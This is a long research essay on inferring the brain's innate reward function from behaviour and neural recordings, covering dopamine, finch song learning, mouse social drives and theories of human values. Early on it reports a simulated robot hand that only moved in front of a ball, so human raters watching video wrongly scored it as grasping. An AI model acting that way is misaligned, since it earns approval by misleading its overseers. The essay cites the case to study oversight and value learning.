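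This problem seems less serious for the innate reward function than for preferences in general, because the innate reward function has the definite job of producing the signals that drive learning. A signal counts as positive if it makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, and this convention also resolves the double negative. Deciding which of an adult's wishes are real preferences requires much more debatable assumptions.

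Even partial knowledge of the planner can be useful. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and people watching on video thought it had succeeded and gave it a good rating. An observer who knew about their mistake could conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, not just move in front of it.

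Lang and Forré assume that people rate behaviour by adding up the rewards for the features they believe it has. An observer who knows all the features and beliefs can then work out the rewards from the ratings, provided the beliefs vary enough. If raters always believe that a robot is either both fast and careful or neither, the observer can work out only the sum of the two rewards. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a full list of the features people use.

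A different approach is to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether people's stated preferences can be brought closer to the model that a learning algorithm assumes. If they can, the algorithm needs less knowledge of the natural planner. Asking people to compare options, instead of watching what they do, also helps because people often don't behave the way they would want a machine to, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

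### How many examples a reward function needs

A shorter reward function should take less data to find, and a standard result in learning theory gives a rough estimate of how much less. Suppose the reward function is at most k bits long, so there are about 2ᵏ candidates. A labelled example is a question about rewards, such as which of two experiences has the higher reward, together with the correct answer.

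A candidate that is wrong about more than a share ε of questions has at most a 1 − ε chance of getting a random one right. Its chance of getting m in a row right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the candidates, the chance that any bad one survives m examples is below 2ᵏ·e^(−εm). To keep this chance under δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

| Length of the reward function | Examples for ε = δ = 1% |
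|---|---|
| 7.5 MB (Yudkowsky's figure for all brain wiring) | 4.2 billion |
| 120 kB (three thousand lines) | 67 million |
| 40 kB (a thousand lines) | 22 million |

Somebody who is awake for 16 hours a day and lives to 80 has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. They could give 22 million answers by answering a question every 76 waking seconds, but 4.2 billion answers would take two and a half lifetimes at one per second. Many people could share the work if their innate reward functions are similar enough. The number of examples needed depends far more on the length of the reward function than on the required confidence, since lowering δ from 1 per cent to one in a million adds only 921 examples.

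These figures are enough under the stated conditions, but they may be higher than necessary. Identifying an arbitrary function that takes 320,000 bits to specify requires at least 320,000 yes-or-no answers, and with well-chosen questions it might not require many more.

But the conditions are demanding. The true reward function has to be among the candidates. The examples have to be independent and come from the same range of situations where we will use the result, since we would learn little about grief from a million questions about food. The answers must all be correct. If some are wrong, a similar bound has 2ε² in place of ε, which raises the number of examples from 22 million to 1.1 billion. Finally, the learner has to find a candidate that fits, and no computer could search through 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs.

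More examples also don't resolve non-identifiability. The bound guarantees only that the remaining candidates predict the correct answers to nearly all questions of the same kind. If the question is what the cat will do next, rewards A and B always predict the same action, so both remain candidates after any number of examples. Answers to questions about what is rewarding could distinguish them, but observers of behaviour don't see those answers.

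### Worms, mice and taxi drivers

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to real animals, on a much smaller scale. In 2018 Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues studied how the worm *C. elegans* moves on a surface warmer at one end than the other. Worms raised with food at a certain temperature tend to return to that temperature, while starved worms avoid it. The researchers assumed that a worm trades off reaching good states against the effort of departing from its unguided movement, and inferred the value of each combination of temperature and rate of temperature change.

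Fed worms appeared to have two strategies: moving towards the temperature they had grown up at, and moving along a line of constant temperature. Both depended on the temperature and on how quickly it was changing, while the behaviour of starved worms depended only on the temperature. The method thus separated two strategies that look similar in a worm's track. However, worms learn which temperature to prefer, so the innate rule may be closer to going where there was food.

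In 2022, Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow inferred reward functions from recordings of mice that had spent a night exploring a dark maze. The maze had 127 junctions and dead ends, one of which had a water spout, and half the mice were thirsty. A mouse that has just drunk may want to go home or explore, so a single fixed reward function would fit its behaviour over the night badly. The researchers instead described its reward as a mixture of several maps, each with one number for every place in the maze, and let the proportions change over time. For the thirsty mice, one map had a high reward at the water spout, as expected.

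Jingyang Ke, Anqi Wu and colleagues developed this idea further in 2025. Their model divides a long recording into stretches, each with its own reward function, and lets the reward depend on where the animal has just been as well as where it is now. Including past locations makes sense in the same maze, because the spout gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a place that was rewarding a moment ago may not be rewarding now. The model described the animals' behaviour better than versions without this dependence on history. Byrnes would presumably put thirst into the reward function directly, which might capture the same effect with fewer parameters.

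Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy method and used it to infer the rewards of human drivers. They had 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxis in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted rewards for 22 features of a route, such as the type of road, the speed and the kinds of turn. On trips not used to fit the model, its predicted route matched about 79 per cent of the driver's route, whereas the fastest route matched about 72 per cent.

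These models contain far less information than the estimates for the full reward function. At 8 bits a number, the taxi drivers' 22 rewards take 176 bits. The two maps of the mouse maze contain 254 numbers, or about 2,000 bits, not counting how the mixture changes over time. A thousand lines of code, at 320,000 bits, would contain about 160 times as much information as the two maps.

Even most of those 2,000 bits are not innate. No gene specifies where the water is in a laboratory maze, or that motorways are worth using. The maps record what mice learned to value during one night, and the innate part might be only a line or two about thirst and a few more about safety and curiosity. Fitting larger models to longer recordings would produce more such maps but might not reveal the rules that generate them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists inverse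 reinforcement learning as one of several techniques to combine in the search for the brain's reward functions, along with neural networks trained on the tasks that brains perform and comparisons between species.

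## Reading the reward function from neural data

Nobody can tell from a cat's movements whether it gets more reward in the kitchen or the garden, but if its brain computes a reward, a recording from the right neurons might show which. Most work so far has been on the neurons that release dopamine. Researchers have also traced the circuits behind particular drives and compared brain activity with artificial neural networks trained on various objectives.

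### Solving for the reward

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into many other parts of the brain, where it affects which connections get stronger. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of these neurons in monkeys matches a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for a step and V is the value function. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording δ and working backwards, since

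r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

This requires knowing V, which is also hidden in the brain. Since δ is a shaped version of r, with V as the potential, recordings of δ alone can identify the reward only up to shaping. We could put any other function of the state in place of V and get a reward function that fits the recordings just as well.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable times and gets a drop of juice a second later. After training, its dopamine neurons respond to the tone and not to the juice, and they go quiet if the juice fails to arrive. Ignoring the discount, two accounts fit:

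| Event | Recorded error | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | +1 | No reward, but the monkey now expects 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Juice after the tone | 0 | Reward of 1, as expected | No reward |
| No juice after the tone | −1 | No reward, although the monkey expected 1 | Reward of −1 |

On account B, the monkey likes the tone, dislikes the silence after it and doesn't care about juice. This seems implausible only because we already know that monkeys like juice. We know much less about whether a stranger's smile, for example, is rewarding in itself or only predicts something else that is.

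Recordings from the start of training can settle the question. If the monkey expects nothing at first, V is zero, and the first errors are the rewards themselves. After that, we can keep track of V by adding up the errors. If each error changes V(tone) by a fifth of its size, the first three drops of juice give:

| Drop | Recorded error at the juice | V(tone), from earlier errors | Sum, or reward |
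|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Third | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

The error shrinks while the reward stays the same. Another option is to measure V separately, for example from neurons whose firing reflects how much reward the animal expects, or from how hard the animal will work to hear the tone.

Early recordings can't distinguish rewards from values that an animal is born with. If evolution gave babies a high value for sweetness because it predicts nourishment, their first taste of sugar would produce the same dopamine response as a true reward. If Byrnes is right that thought assessors contribute to the reward, solving for r in an adult would give both the innate part of the reward function and what the assessors have learned.

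Mineault and colleagues also propose combining neural recordings with inverse reinforcement learning, which few researchers have tried. This wouldn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If we take Cao and colleagues' formula for the noisy cat's reward and substitute it into the equation for δ, both value terms cancel, which leaves an average error of

λ log π(a|s)

A fully trained cat's errors would therefore contain the same information as its choices, and rewards A and B would produce the same recordings. The recordings could still show whether the cat chooses the way the formula assumes, which would be useful evidence about the planner.

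### Does dopamine signal one error, or any?

All this assumes that dopamine neurons broadcast a single δ, but some also respond to an animal's position, its speed or what it sees. In 2024 Rachel Lee, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that this happens because each neuron calculates a prediction error from only some features of the situation. In mice running through a virtual maze, responses to events along the way varied widely from neuron to neuron, but responses to the reward at the end were much more uniform, as the model predicts. If the model is right, we would have to combine signals from many neurons to recover V, but the part of the signal that reflects the reward itself might be fairly easy to find.

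Other researchers deny that dopamine signals prediction errors. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that an animal then looks back for what came before. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response grew over time. On the usual theory, it should stay about the same, because a mouse can't predict the next drop, or shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. In 2025 Lechan Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied with experiments in which mice received extra, unsignalled rewards between trials. A prediction-error model explained the results if it also represented the time between trials, and it did so better than the rival model.

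If Namboodiri is right, solving the equation for r would produce a number that isn't the reward. This dispute is mostly about experiments with mice and sugar water, where the experimenter knows what the reward is supposed to be. Birdsong is a harder case because the bird receives no external reward.

### How a finch marks its own song

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually his father, and then practises until his own song resembles it. He has normally memorised the tutor's song by about 35 days of age, and his own song settles at around 90 days. He is not fed for singing well. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, a learner like this has to construct an internal reward function.

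In 2016, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons signal the resulting errors (*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*). They implanted electrodes in 26 adult finches. While a bird sang, a computer detected a chosen syllable and, a little under half the time, played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it. This should have made it seem to the bird that he had sung the syllable badly.

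Seventeen of the 125 recorded neurons responded to these errors. Their firing fell by an average of 75 per cent shortly after a distorted syllable. When the computer left the syllable alone, their firing rose by 77 per cent when the distortion would have come. These 17 neurons included 13 of the 14 known to connect to Area X, a region that finches need for learning song.

When Gadagkar and colleagues played distorted and undistorted songs to birds that were not singing, the same neurons responded equally to both. So the distorted sound was bad because it was a poor rendition of what the bird was trying to sing, not because the birds disliked the noise itself.

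A second experiment tested whether the signal depends on expectations. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable 49 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time. If we count a clean syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0, a bird that has learned these odds should have the following errors:

| | Predicted error | Measured change in firing |
|---|---|---|
| Often-distorted syllable, clean this time | +0.49 | +67% |
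| Rarely distorted syllable, clean this time | +0.20 | +22% |
| Often-distorted syllable, distorted this time | −0.51 | −59% |
| Rarely distorted syllable, distorted this time | −0.80 | −63% |

The positive errors fit quite well. The first was predicted to be about two and a half times the second, and the measured ratio is about three. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that the bird compares his song both with the stored template and with how well he has been singing it lately. The negative errors fit badly, because a distortion that should have surprised the bird had hardly more effect than one he could expect. Dopamine neurons in mammals have the same limitation, perhaps because a neuron that already fires slowly has little room to fire less. Solving for r from these recordings could therefore underestimate how bad the worst outcomes are.

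The recordings also don't show where the comparison with the template happens. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) identified a likely region, which receives input from auditory areas and connects to the dopamine neurons. Its neurons responded quickly to disruptive sounds during singing but not at other times, and birds with damage there learned their songs poorly. Nobody yet knows how the brain stores the template or carries out the comparison.

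### A female in the next cage

Finches sing to court females as well as to practise. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, measured how the error signal changes when a female is present. They used a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it, and recorded the light through a thin optical fibre.

When a male sang alone, dopamine in Area X reflected errors in his song at all 19 recording sites, but in a neighbouring part of the striatum it did so at only 2 of 9. Both regions responded to a light that signalled to a thirsty bird that water was available. The brain thus seems to send signals about song errors mainly to the region used for learning song, and signals about water more widely. This is some evidence that the reward function returns several numbers, each for a different part of the brain.

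With a female present, the standardised difference between responses to clean and distorted syllables fell from 7.4 to 3.4. Thirsty males also became less likely to go for water, and their dopamine response to the light shrank. A call from the female during the male's song now produced a strong response in Area X. Her calls had little effect when he wasn't singing, and neither knocks nor recorded female calls had the same effect as her live calls.

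So a list of what is rewarding has to include the conditions under which each item applies. A researcher who recorded only from solitary males would have found the rule about matching the tutor but missed the one about female calls. Similarly, scanning a person alone in a laboratory might reveal little about what that person finds rewarding at a party.

### From practice to finished song

The experiments with distorted sound used adult birds that already knew their song. In 2025, two groups published studies of young birds while they were learning theirs.

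Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine in Area X of six young male birds aged 61 to 100 days and followed 25 syllables. They described each rendition of a syllable with 124 acoustic numbers and measured how far the rendition was from the bird's own adult version of the syllable. They compared this distance with the average for the previous 11 renditions.

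In 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the renditions that had improved most, and in all 25 it fell after those that had worsened most. Over the next several hundred renditions, a syllable tended to move towards the variants that had come with more dopamine.

Kasdin and colleagues could also distinguish a prediction error from a simple mismatch with the target. They found that dopamine was higher when the current rendition was better and lower when earlier ones had been better, with recent renditions counting most. A signal of mismatch alone would depend only on the current rendition. Here V is a running average of past quality, and because the microphone recorded all those renditions, the researchers could estimate V independently of dopamine. Few other experiments come so close to meeting the conditions for solving for r.

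However, Kasdin and colleagues measured quality by the distance to what the bird eventually sang, not to what his tutor sang. If dopamine steers the song, renditions closer to the final song would come with more dopamine whatever the bird was aiming for. A further analysis helps with this. They found that when a young bird was adding a sound from the tutor's song to a syllable, renditions with that sound came with more dopamine than renditions without it. They also concede that their recordings don't prove that dopamine causes the learning, and that proving it would require switching dopamine on and off for particular syllables during development.

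Experiments that remove dopamine also provide evidence for a causal role. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which young birds with depleted dopamine in Area X copied their tutors' songs badly.

The second group was at Duke University, where young males practised alone in soundproof rooms, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025). Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, also found that dopamine tracks the quality of each rendition, but that the firing of dopamine neurons isn't the only thing that releases it. Neurons that help produce the song can also raise dopamine locally through another chemical, acetylcholine. Birds need both chemicals to learn, although only dopamine tracks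 quality. An electrode in the midbrain and an optical fibre in Area X may therefore give different readings, and it isn't obvious which one belongs in the equation.

*Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, a preprint by Xiao and Roberts (2026), reports a finding similar to the one about the monkey and the tone. As a song matures, bursts of dopamine move from later parts of the song to its beginning. A researcher who recorded only from adults might conclude that finches find it rewarding to start singing, when the start may only predict what comes later. The burst still has a function after learning, since adult birds' songs gradually deteriorated when Xiao and Roberts suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of the song.

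### What the finch inherits

Taken together, the finch experiments suggest a rule something like this:

```
if young and tutor_singing: store(song)
if singing and alone: reward = similarity(own_song, stored_song)
if singing and female_near: reward = female_call
```

These lines have about 150 characters, or 1,200 bits. They are too simple, since song errors still have some effect during courtship, and `similarity` stands for a comparison that nobody has yet worked out. The bird learns the template, which would take about 4,000 bits, over three times as many as the rule, assuming about four syllables per bird, 124 numbers per syllable and 8 bits per number.

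The genome does seem to specify some features of the song. Makoto Araki and colleagues reported in 2016 that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches copied their foster parents' syllables but separated them with the gaps typical of zebra finches. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory cortex that respond to those gaps. An innate preference for a certain rhythm might help a young bird choose the right species to copy, and would take far fewer bits to specify than a whole song.

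Asterisk treats the finch's evaluation of its song as something like one of Byrnes's thought assessors. The resemblance is loose, because no one has shown which innate signal, if any, trains the finch to recognise a good match.

It has taken many laboratories more than a decade to get this far with one reward in one species, even with two big advantages: the finch has a separate set of brain regions for song, and researchers knew from its behaviour what it was trying to copy.

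Without such a candidate, recordings are much harder to interpret. The Simons Foundation's *Exploring the Role of Dopamine in Natural Behaviors* (2023) reports evidence that dopamine plays a part in learning even without external reward. In one set of experiments, a depth camera filmed mice as they wandered around an empty arena. A program then divided their movements into pieces of less than a second, such as a turn or a pause. Dopamine in the striatum rose and fell throughout. When a movement coincided with high dopamine, the mouse tended to make that movement more often for a while afterwards. The researchers produced the same effect by using light to trigger dopamine release whenever the mouse made a chosen movement.

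This looks like reinforcement, but nobody knows what the mice were being rewarded for, if anything. It might have been novelty, exercise or safety, or the fluctuations might have been random and served only to vary their behaviour.

### Tracing the need for company

Researchers can also start from a drive, rather than from dopamine, and look for the neurons that produce it. Asterisk cites a 2025 study of loneliness in mice, from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, as evidence that the hypothalamus shapes social behaviour. After several days alone, a mouse interacts with other mice much more than usual, just as a hungry animal eats more. Some strains of mice react to isolation much more strongly than others, which suggests that genes affect the strength of the need for company.

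Dulac and colleagues recorded from neurons in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus and found one group that was active while a mouse was alone and another that became active when the mouse rejoined its companions. Switching the groups on and off with light changed the mice's behaviour. The first group produces the need for company, and mice avoid places where it is switched on. The second produces something like social satiety. The two groups are connected to each other and to areas involved in reward and emotion.

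The study also suggests that the circuit detects company by touch. Mice that could see, hear and smell others through a divider, but not touch them, still behaved when reunited as if they had been alone. A circuit that relies on touch needs no innate description of a mouse, so its specification could be quite short. It is unknown whether the human version also depends on touch, though many people find some comfort in a phone call.

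This approach gets around part of the shaping problem. A neuron that becomes active in isolation, does so without training and makes the mouse uncomfortable is a good candidate for part of the reward function, whatever the animal has learned to expect. But to write the rule, we would also need to measure how quickly loneliness builds up, how much an hour of company reduces it, and how it competes with hunger. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has studied a similar question about sex and described a circuit in which a mouse's internal drive and contact with another mouse combine to allow mating.

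A full inventory would take many studies like these. If each covered two cell types, as Dulac's did, the 452 types in the human hypothalamus alone would require 226 studies. At four years per study, that would take ten laboratories about 90 years, or fifty laboratories about 18. The brainstem would add many more types, but some types probably have nothing to do with reward, and researchers could test several at once. In Asterisk, Marblestone expects the work to require very large brain-mapping projects, and to take more than a few years even then.

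### What a wiring map adds

A map of which neurons connect to which would show researchers where reward might come from, since anything that contributes to a dopamine neuron's signal must reach it through its inputs. Mineault and colleagues suggest using such maps to find the parts of the cortex that supply learned rewards.

The inputs to dopamine neurons may be hard to interpret. In 2016 Ju Tian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues recorded from neurons in seven areas of the mouse brain that connect directly to dopamine neurons. Most of these neurons carried a mixture of r and V, although the researchers had hoped to find the two terms of the equation arriving from separate places.

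Complete maps exist only for small brains. In 2024, researchers finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. That is a tiny part of the mouse's brain, and it belongs to the learning subsystem. A map of the hypothalamus would be much more useful for recovering the innate reward function.

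In flies, a wiring map has already helped researchers test an idea about what a circuit is for. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network whose connections copied those in the fly's visual system. The map didn't show how strongly each neuron responds, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion. The trained network then predicted how real neurons of many types respond to moving patterns, although it hadn't been trained on recordings from them. Many networks were consistent with the wiring, and adding the assumption about the task narrowed them to ones that behaved like a fly. A wrong assumption would presumably have produced worse predictions, so the method tests the assumption.

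### Matching brains to trained networks

The same idea can be applied to large brains without a map, and is now a popular way to study the cortex. Researchers train an artificial network on a task the brain might perform, such as naming the object in a photograph. They show the same pictures to the network and to a monkey, fit a formula that predicts the activity of each of the monkey's neurons from the activity of the network's units, and then test the formula on new pictures. If networks trained on one objective consistently predict the neurons better than networks trained on another, the first objective may be closer to the brain's own.

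Mineault and colleagues examined how well this works for identifying objectives and found discouraging results. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they match brain recordings. Scores on nine sets of visual data had stayed flat for six years, while the networks improved greatly at nearly everything else. Networks that got very good at classifying images became slightly worse matches for the brain.

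They offer several possible explanations. The networks on the benchmark may be too similar to one another. The scores are also noisy, and small changes in how researchers calculate them can change the ranking. When the formula has far more adjustable weights than there are pictures, a good score may reflect the formula's flexibility as much as any likeness between the network and the brain.

Networks trained on different objectives can predict brain activity equally well, and for reward functions this is the most important objection. Networks that learn from unlabelled images predict the visual cortex as well as networks that learn from labelled ones. In one study, researchers recorded brain activity from English speakers listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word matched this activity well, and some people had taken results like this as evidence that the brain constantly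 predicts words. But a network trained to translate German into English matched it equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so they can hardly have been translating from German. Both networks presumably matched because they had learned useful facts about English.

Larger networks don't seem to solve the problem. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf published a comparison of more than 600 vision networks they had trained under controlled conditions, varying the networks' size and the amount of training data. As the networks grew, their mistakes and successes became more like people's, but their match to neurons in the visual system levelled off.

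Better tests might still separate the objectives. Most of the recordings on the benchmark are over a decade old, and nobody designed them for this purpose. Researchers could instead choose pictures for which two networks predict very different brain activity, show those to the animal and see which prediction is right. They could also try a much wider range of objectives, since engineers trained most of the benchmark's networks for other reasons.

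Even a complete success would answer only part of the question, because the method has mostly been used to study what trains the cortex to see and understand speech. On Byrnes's theory, that training happens largely within the learning subsystem, and an animal that loves company could have the same visual cortex as one that avoids it. To find rewards this way, researchers would have to train whole agents with different reward functions, then compare the agents' behaviour and internal activity with an animal's behaviour and brain activity in situations where those rewards matter.

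### What is possible in humans

Most of these experiments involve surgery, implanted fibres or added genes, which rules them out for healthy people. Human studies rely mainly on functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow. These studies have found signals resembling prediction errors in the human striatum, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. At a common resolution of 2 millimetres, the human hypothalamus fills at most about 500 of the cubes that make up the image. The hypothalamus has nearly as many cell types, and they are mixed together, so an image can't show which type is active.

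A few patients who need electrodes placed deep in their brains agree to take part in experiments during the surgery. In 2016 Kenneth Kishida, Read Montague and colleagues reported dopamine measurements from 17 people with Parkinson's disease as they played an investment game. The signal reflected both how much better or worse a bet turned out than expected and how the patient would have done with a different bet. Anyone who applied the simple equation to these recordings would mistake regret about the other bet for part of the reward. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, so these patients may not be typical.

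The choice of tasks is another limitation, and an easier one to fix. Mineault and colleagues point out that human studies of reward mostly use gambling games and small sums of money, which isolate a single mechanism. Money is a learned reward, so these games reveal little about innate ones. They recommend studying decisions that involve intrinsic rewards in more natural situations. For example, a study of people meeting a friend after a week alone might tell us more about social reward than another gambling study would.

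The most practical way to learn about human circuits may be to find out what a type of neuron does in mice, then look for the matching type in donated human brains. People with rare mutations provide a check, as children without leptin did for hunger. This comparison with mice won't work for neurons that mice lack, or for circuits that have evolved a new use in people, and some of the social drives we would most like to understand may depend on such neurons or circuits.

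### Using a limit on length

A limit on the length of the innate reward function would help most with dopamine, where the difficulty is choosing among shaped versions of the same reward. Account B of the monkey needs a separate reward for every sight or sound that predicts juice, and a separate penalty for every disappointment. If picking out one such cue takes 20 bits and its reward takes 8, a limit of 320,000 bits (the figure for a thousand lines of code) leaves room for about 11,000 cues. An adult human has probably learned more than that. Account A needs only one rule about juice, however many cues the monkey learns. The shorter account could still be wrong if evolution added some shaping rewards.

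A limit on the reward function's information would give researchers a rough idea of when to stop tracing circuits. A limit of 320,000 bits has room for about a hundred drives as complicated as hunger. If researchers had traced that many circuits and those circuits still didn't explain many of people's wants, either the limit would be wrong or the remaining wants would have to come from learning.

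Limiting the length of the objective would help little in the comparison with trained networks. "Predict the next word" and "translate this sentence" each take a line or two of code once the network and the data exist, so a limit that allows one also allows the other. Researchers need experiments that can distinguish between two short objectives.

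## Whether the innate reward function determines human values

Suppose researchers had finished all these experiments and could print the innate reward function as a 40 kB file. The file would contain rules about sugar, pain and being with other people, and perhaps about friends' moods, but nothing about democracy, gardening or keeping promises. People care about all three of these, and some have died for democracy. How much researchers could learn about human values from the file depends on what else shapes those values.

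People also use the word "values" in different ways. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. This definition is broad enough to include a preference for one brand of chocolate. Byrnes would call most such preferences desires. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, uses the word more narrowly on the podcast AXRP, to mean roughly the tendencies that people want to keep and that others encourage in them. For example, a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript might happily take a pill that reversed this, but would probably refuse one that made them a worse person.

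### Small generators and complex values

The limit Wentworth draws from the size of the genome applies to the innate generators of human values, not to the values themselves. He hopes researchers could work out these generators and give an AI the kind of data that people get while growing up. The AI should then be able to reconstruct human values, apart from the usual differences between people from similar backgrounds.

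Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis, which sounds like the opposite view, holds that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program or principle captures them. For example, a machine told to maximise happiness might keep everyone on a pleasant drug. Adding "but let them make their own choices" rules that out but allows some other disaster, and each fix makes the principle longer. Leaving out even one value could be disastrous. A machine that understood every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever.

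The two views are compatible, and both Wentworth and Yudkowsky accept them. Short generators can produce complicated values by taking in a lot of data, just as a short training program can produce terabytes of weights. Yudkowsky gave the 7.5 MB figure for the brain's wiring instructions, and said in the same message that an adult contains far more information than that.

Even the generators are complex by the thesis's standards. "Maximise happiness" has 18 characters, or 144 bits, whereas a thousand lines of code take up 320,000 bits. Nobody would arrive at that code by thinking hard about ethics. A conflict arises only if someone concludes that adult values must have a short description because the innate part does.

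### Reward, learner and experience

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a person's values come from a reward function, a learning algorithm and a life. One way to describe the values is to describe all three and then run the learner:

K(values) ≤ K(reward) + K(learner) + K(experience) + c

Here "values" means everything one adult would prefer in any situation, and "learner" means the brain's learning rules and initial layout. "Experience" means everything that reached the person's senses and the chance events in their brain's growth. The constant c covers the instructions for combining these parts.

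| Term | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 320,000 bits | A thousand lines of code |
| Learner | Up to 60 million bits | Yudkowsky's figure for all brain wiring |
| Experience: words heard while growing up | 600 million bits | 100 million words of 6 characters, at 1 bit a character |
| Experience: sight up to the age of 20 | 4 quadrillion bits | 10 million bits a second from one eye, uncompressed |

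Experience supplies far more information than the reward function, even if we count only words. At the rate in the table, one eye sends the brain 60 million bits every six seconds. Most of that is repetitive and the brain keeps very little of it, but the reward function's length doesn't limit how much the brain keeps.

Byrnes illustrates this with his own tastes in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*. He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and there are obviously not 5,000 genes for liking them. Some genes affect his sense of taste, and others presumably affect what he finds beautiful. If he had had his first kiss by the Charles River, he would probably like it a bit more. He thinks it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe the reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe an adult's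 likes and desires.

AlphaZero is a misleading guide here. It generated its own games, so in principle anyone could recreate its whole experience from its program, the rules of chess and a random seed, which makes its third term tiny. A person's experience comes from outside, and much of it consists of other people's words and actions, which are shaped by thousands of years of history.

But the inequality gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove the complexity-of-value thesis. Someone could travel the world, read thousands of books and end up caring about nothing except their children. Learning algorithms also have to favour simple patterns, or they would memorise their data and be useless in new situations. This bias may keep values much simpler than the experience that produced them. The better evidence for complexity is that philosophers have proposed short principles for centuries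 and other people keep finding exceptions to them.

### Why culture makes the description shorter

Describing someone's values takes much less information if the reader grew up in the same culture:

K(values|culture) ≤ K(reward) + K(learner) + K(experience|culture) + c

The reader already knows what promises, rivers and football clubs are, and roughly how people feel about them. The reader lacks only the person's own history, such as who their friends are and what happened to them at school.

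The description can often leave out the history as well. If it takes 20 bits to pick one concept out of a million and 8 bits to record how much the person likes it, then Byrnes's 5,000 likes come to 140,000 bits, or 17.5 kB. That is less than half the size of the imagined file of innate rewards, although the same likes might take billions of lines to describe to someone who had never heard of chocolate. But the list doesn't fully describe his values, because it leaves out how he would choose between Dani and the river, or what he would think of something he has never come across. The neighbour also needs her own description, because she isn't part of the shared culture.

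### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner have proposed shard theory, an account of how reward and experience combine. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. For example, when a friend smiles at your joke, an innate circuit rewards you. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell the joke. Similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and after many such events you have a friendship shard.

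Pope and Turner acknowledge that much of this comes from Byrnes's picture of the brain. On AXRP, Pope describes the innate rewards as very simple, giving the examples of a reward for detecting glucose or a smiling face. He also mentions some innate influences that aren't rewards, including a baby's tendency to look at faces, which affects what the baby learns about.

On this theory, the same reward function can lead to very different values, because what a person comes to care about depends on which events brought the reward and what they were thinking at the time. The theory also holds that people don't try to maximise the reward itself. Someone with a strong friendship shard would probably turn down a device that triggered the smile circuit all day, because the shard makes them want their friend.

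If the theory is right, knowing the innate reward function would not help much in predicting any one person's values. It might still help to predict the values people share fairly well, since nearly everyone grows up around smiling faces.

### What twin studies show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He thinks it revives the blank-slate view of the mind, in which people start with a few crude rewards and learn everything else, and he argues that twin studies contradict it.

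Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences:

h² = variance due to genes / total variance

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people, so a simple estimate of heritability is twice the difference between their correlations. Suppose answers to a question about politics correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. The estimated heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. Growing up in the same home accounts for another 0.2, and everything else, including survey errors, accounts for the remaining 0.4. The method assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their answers.

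Tinca Polderman, Danielle Posthuma and colleagues combined 2,748 twin studies in 2015 and found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits. Sharing a home typically had little effect. Miller puts the heritability of political values and the main personality traits at about 0.4, and says food preferences, religiosity and vegetarianism are heritable too. A 2019 review of 476 estimates found an average heritability of 0.24 for behaviour in other animals.

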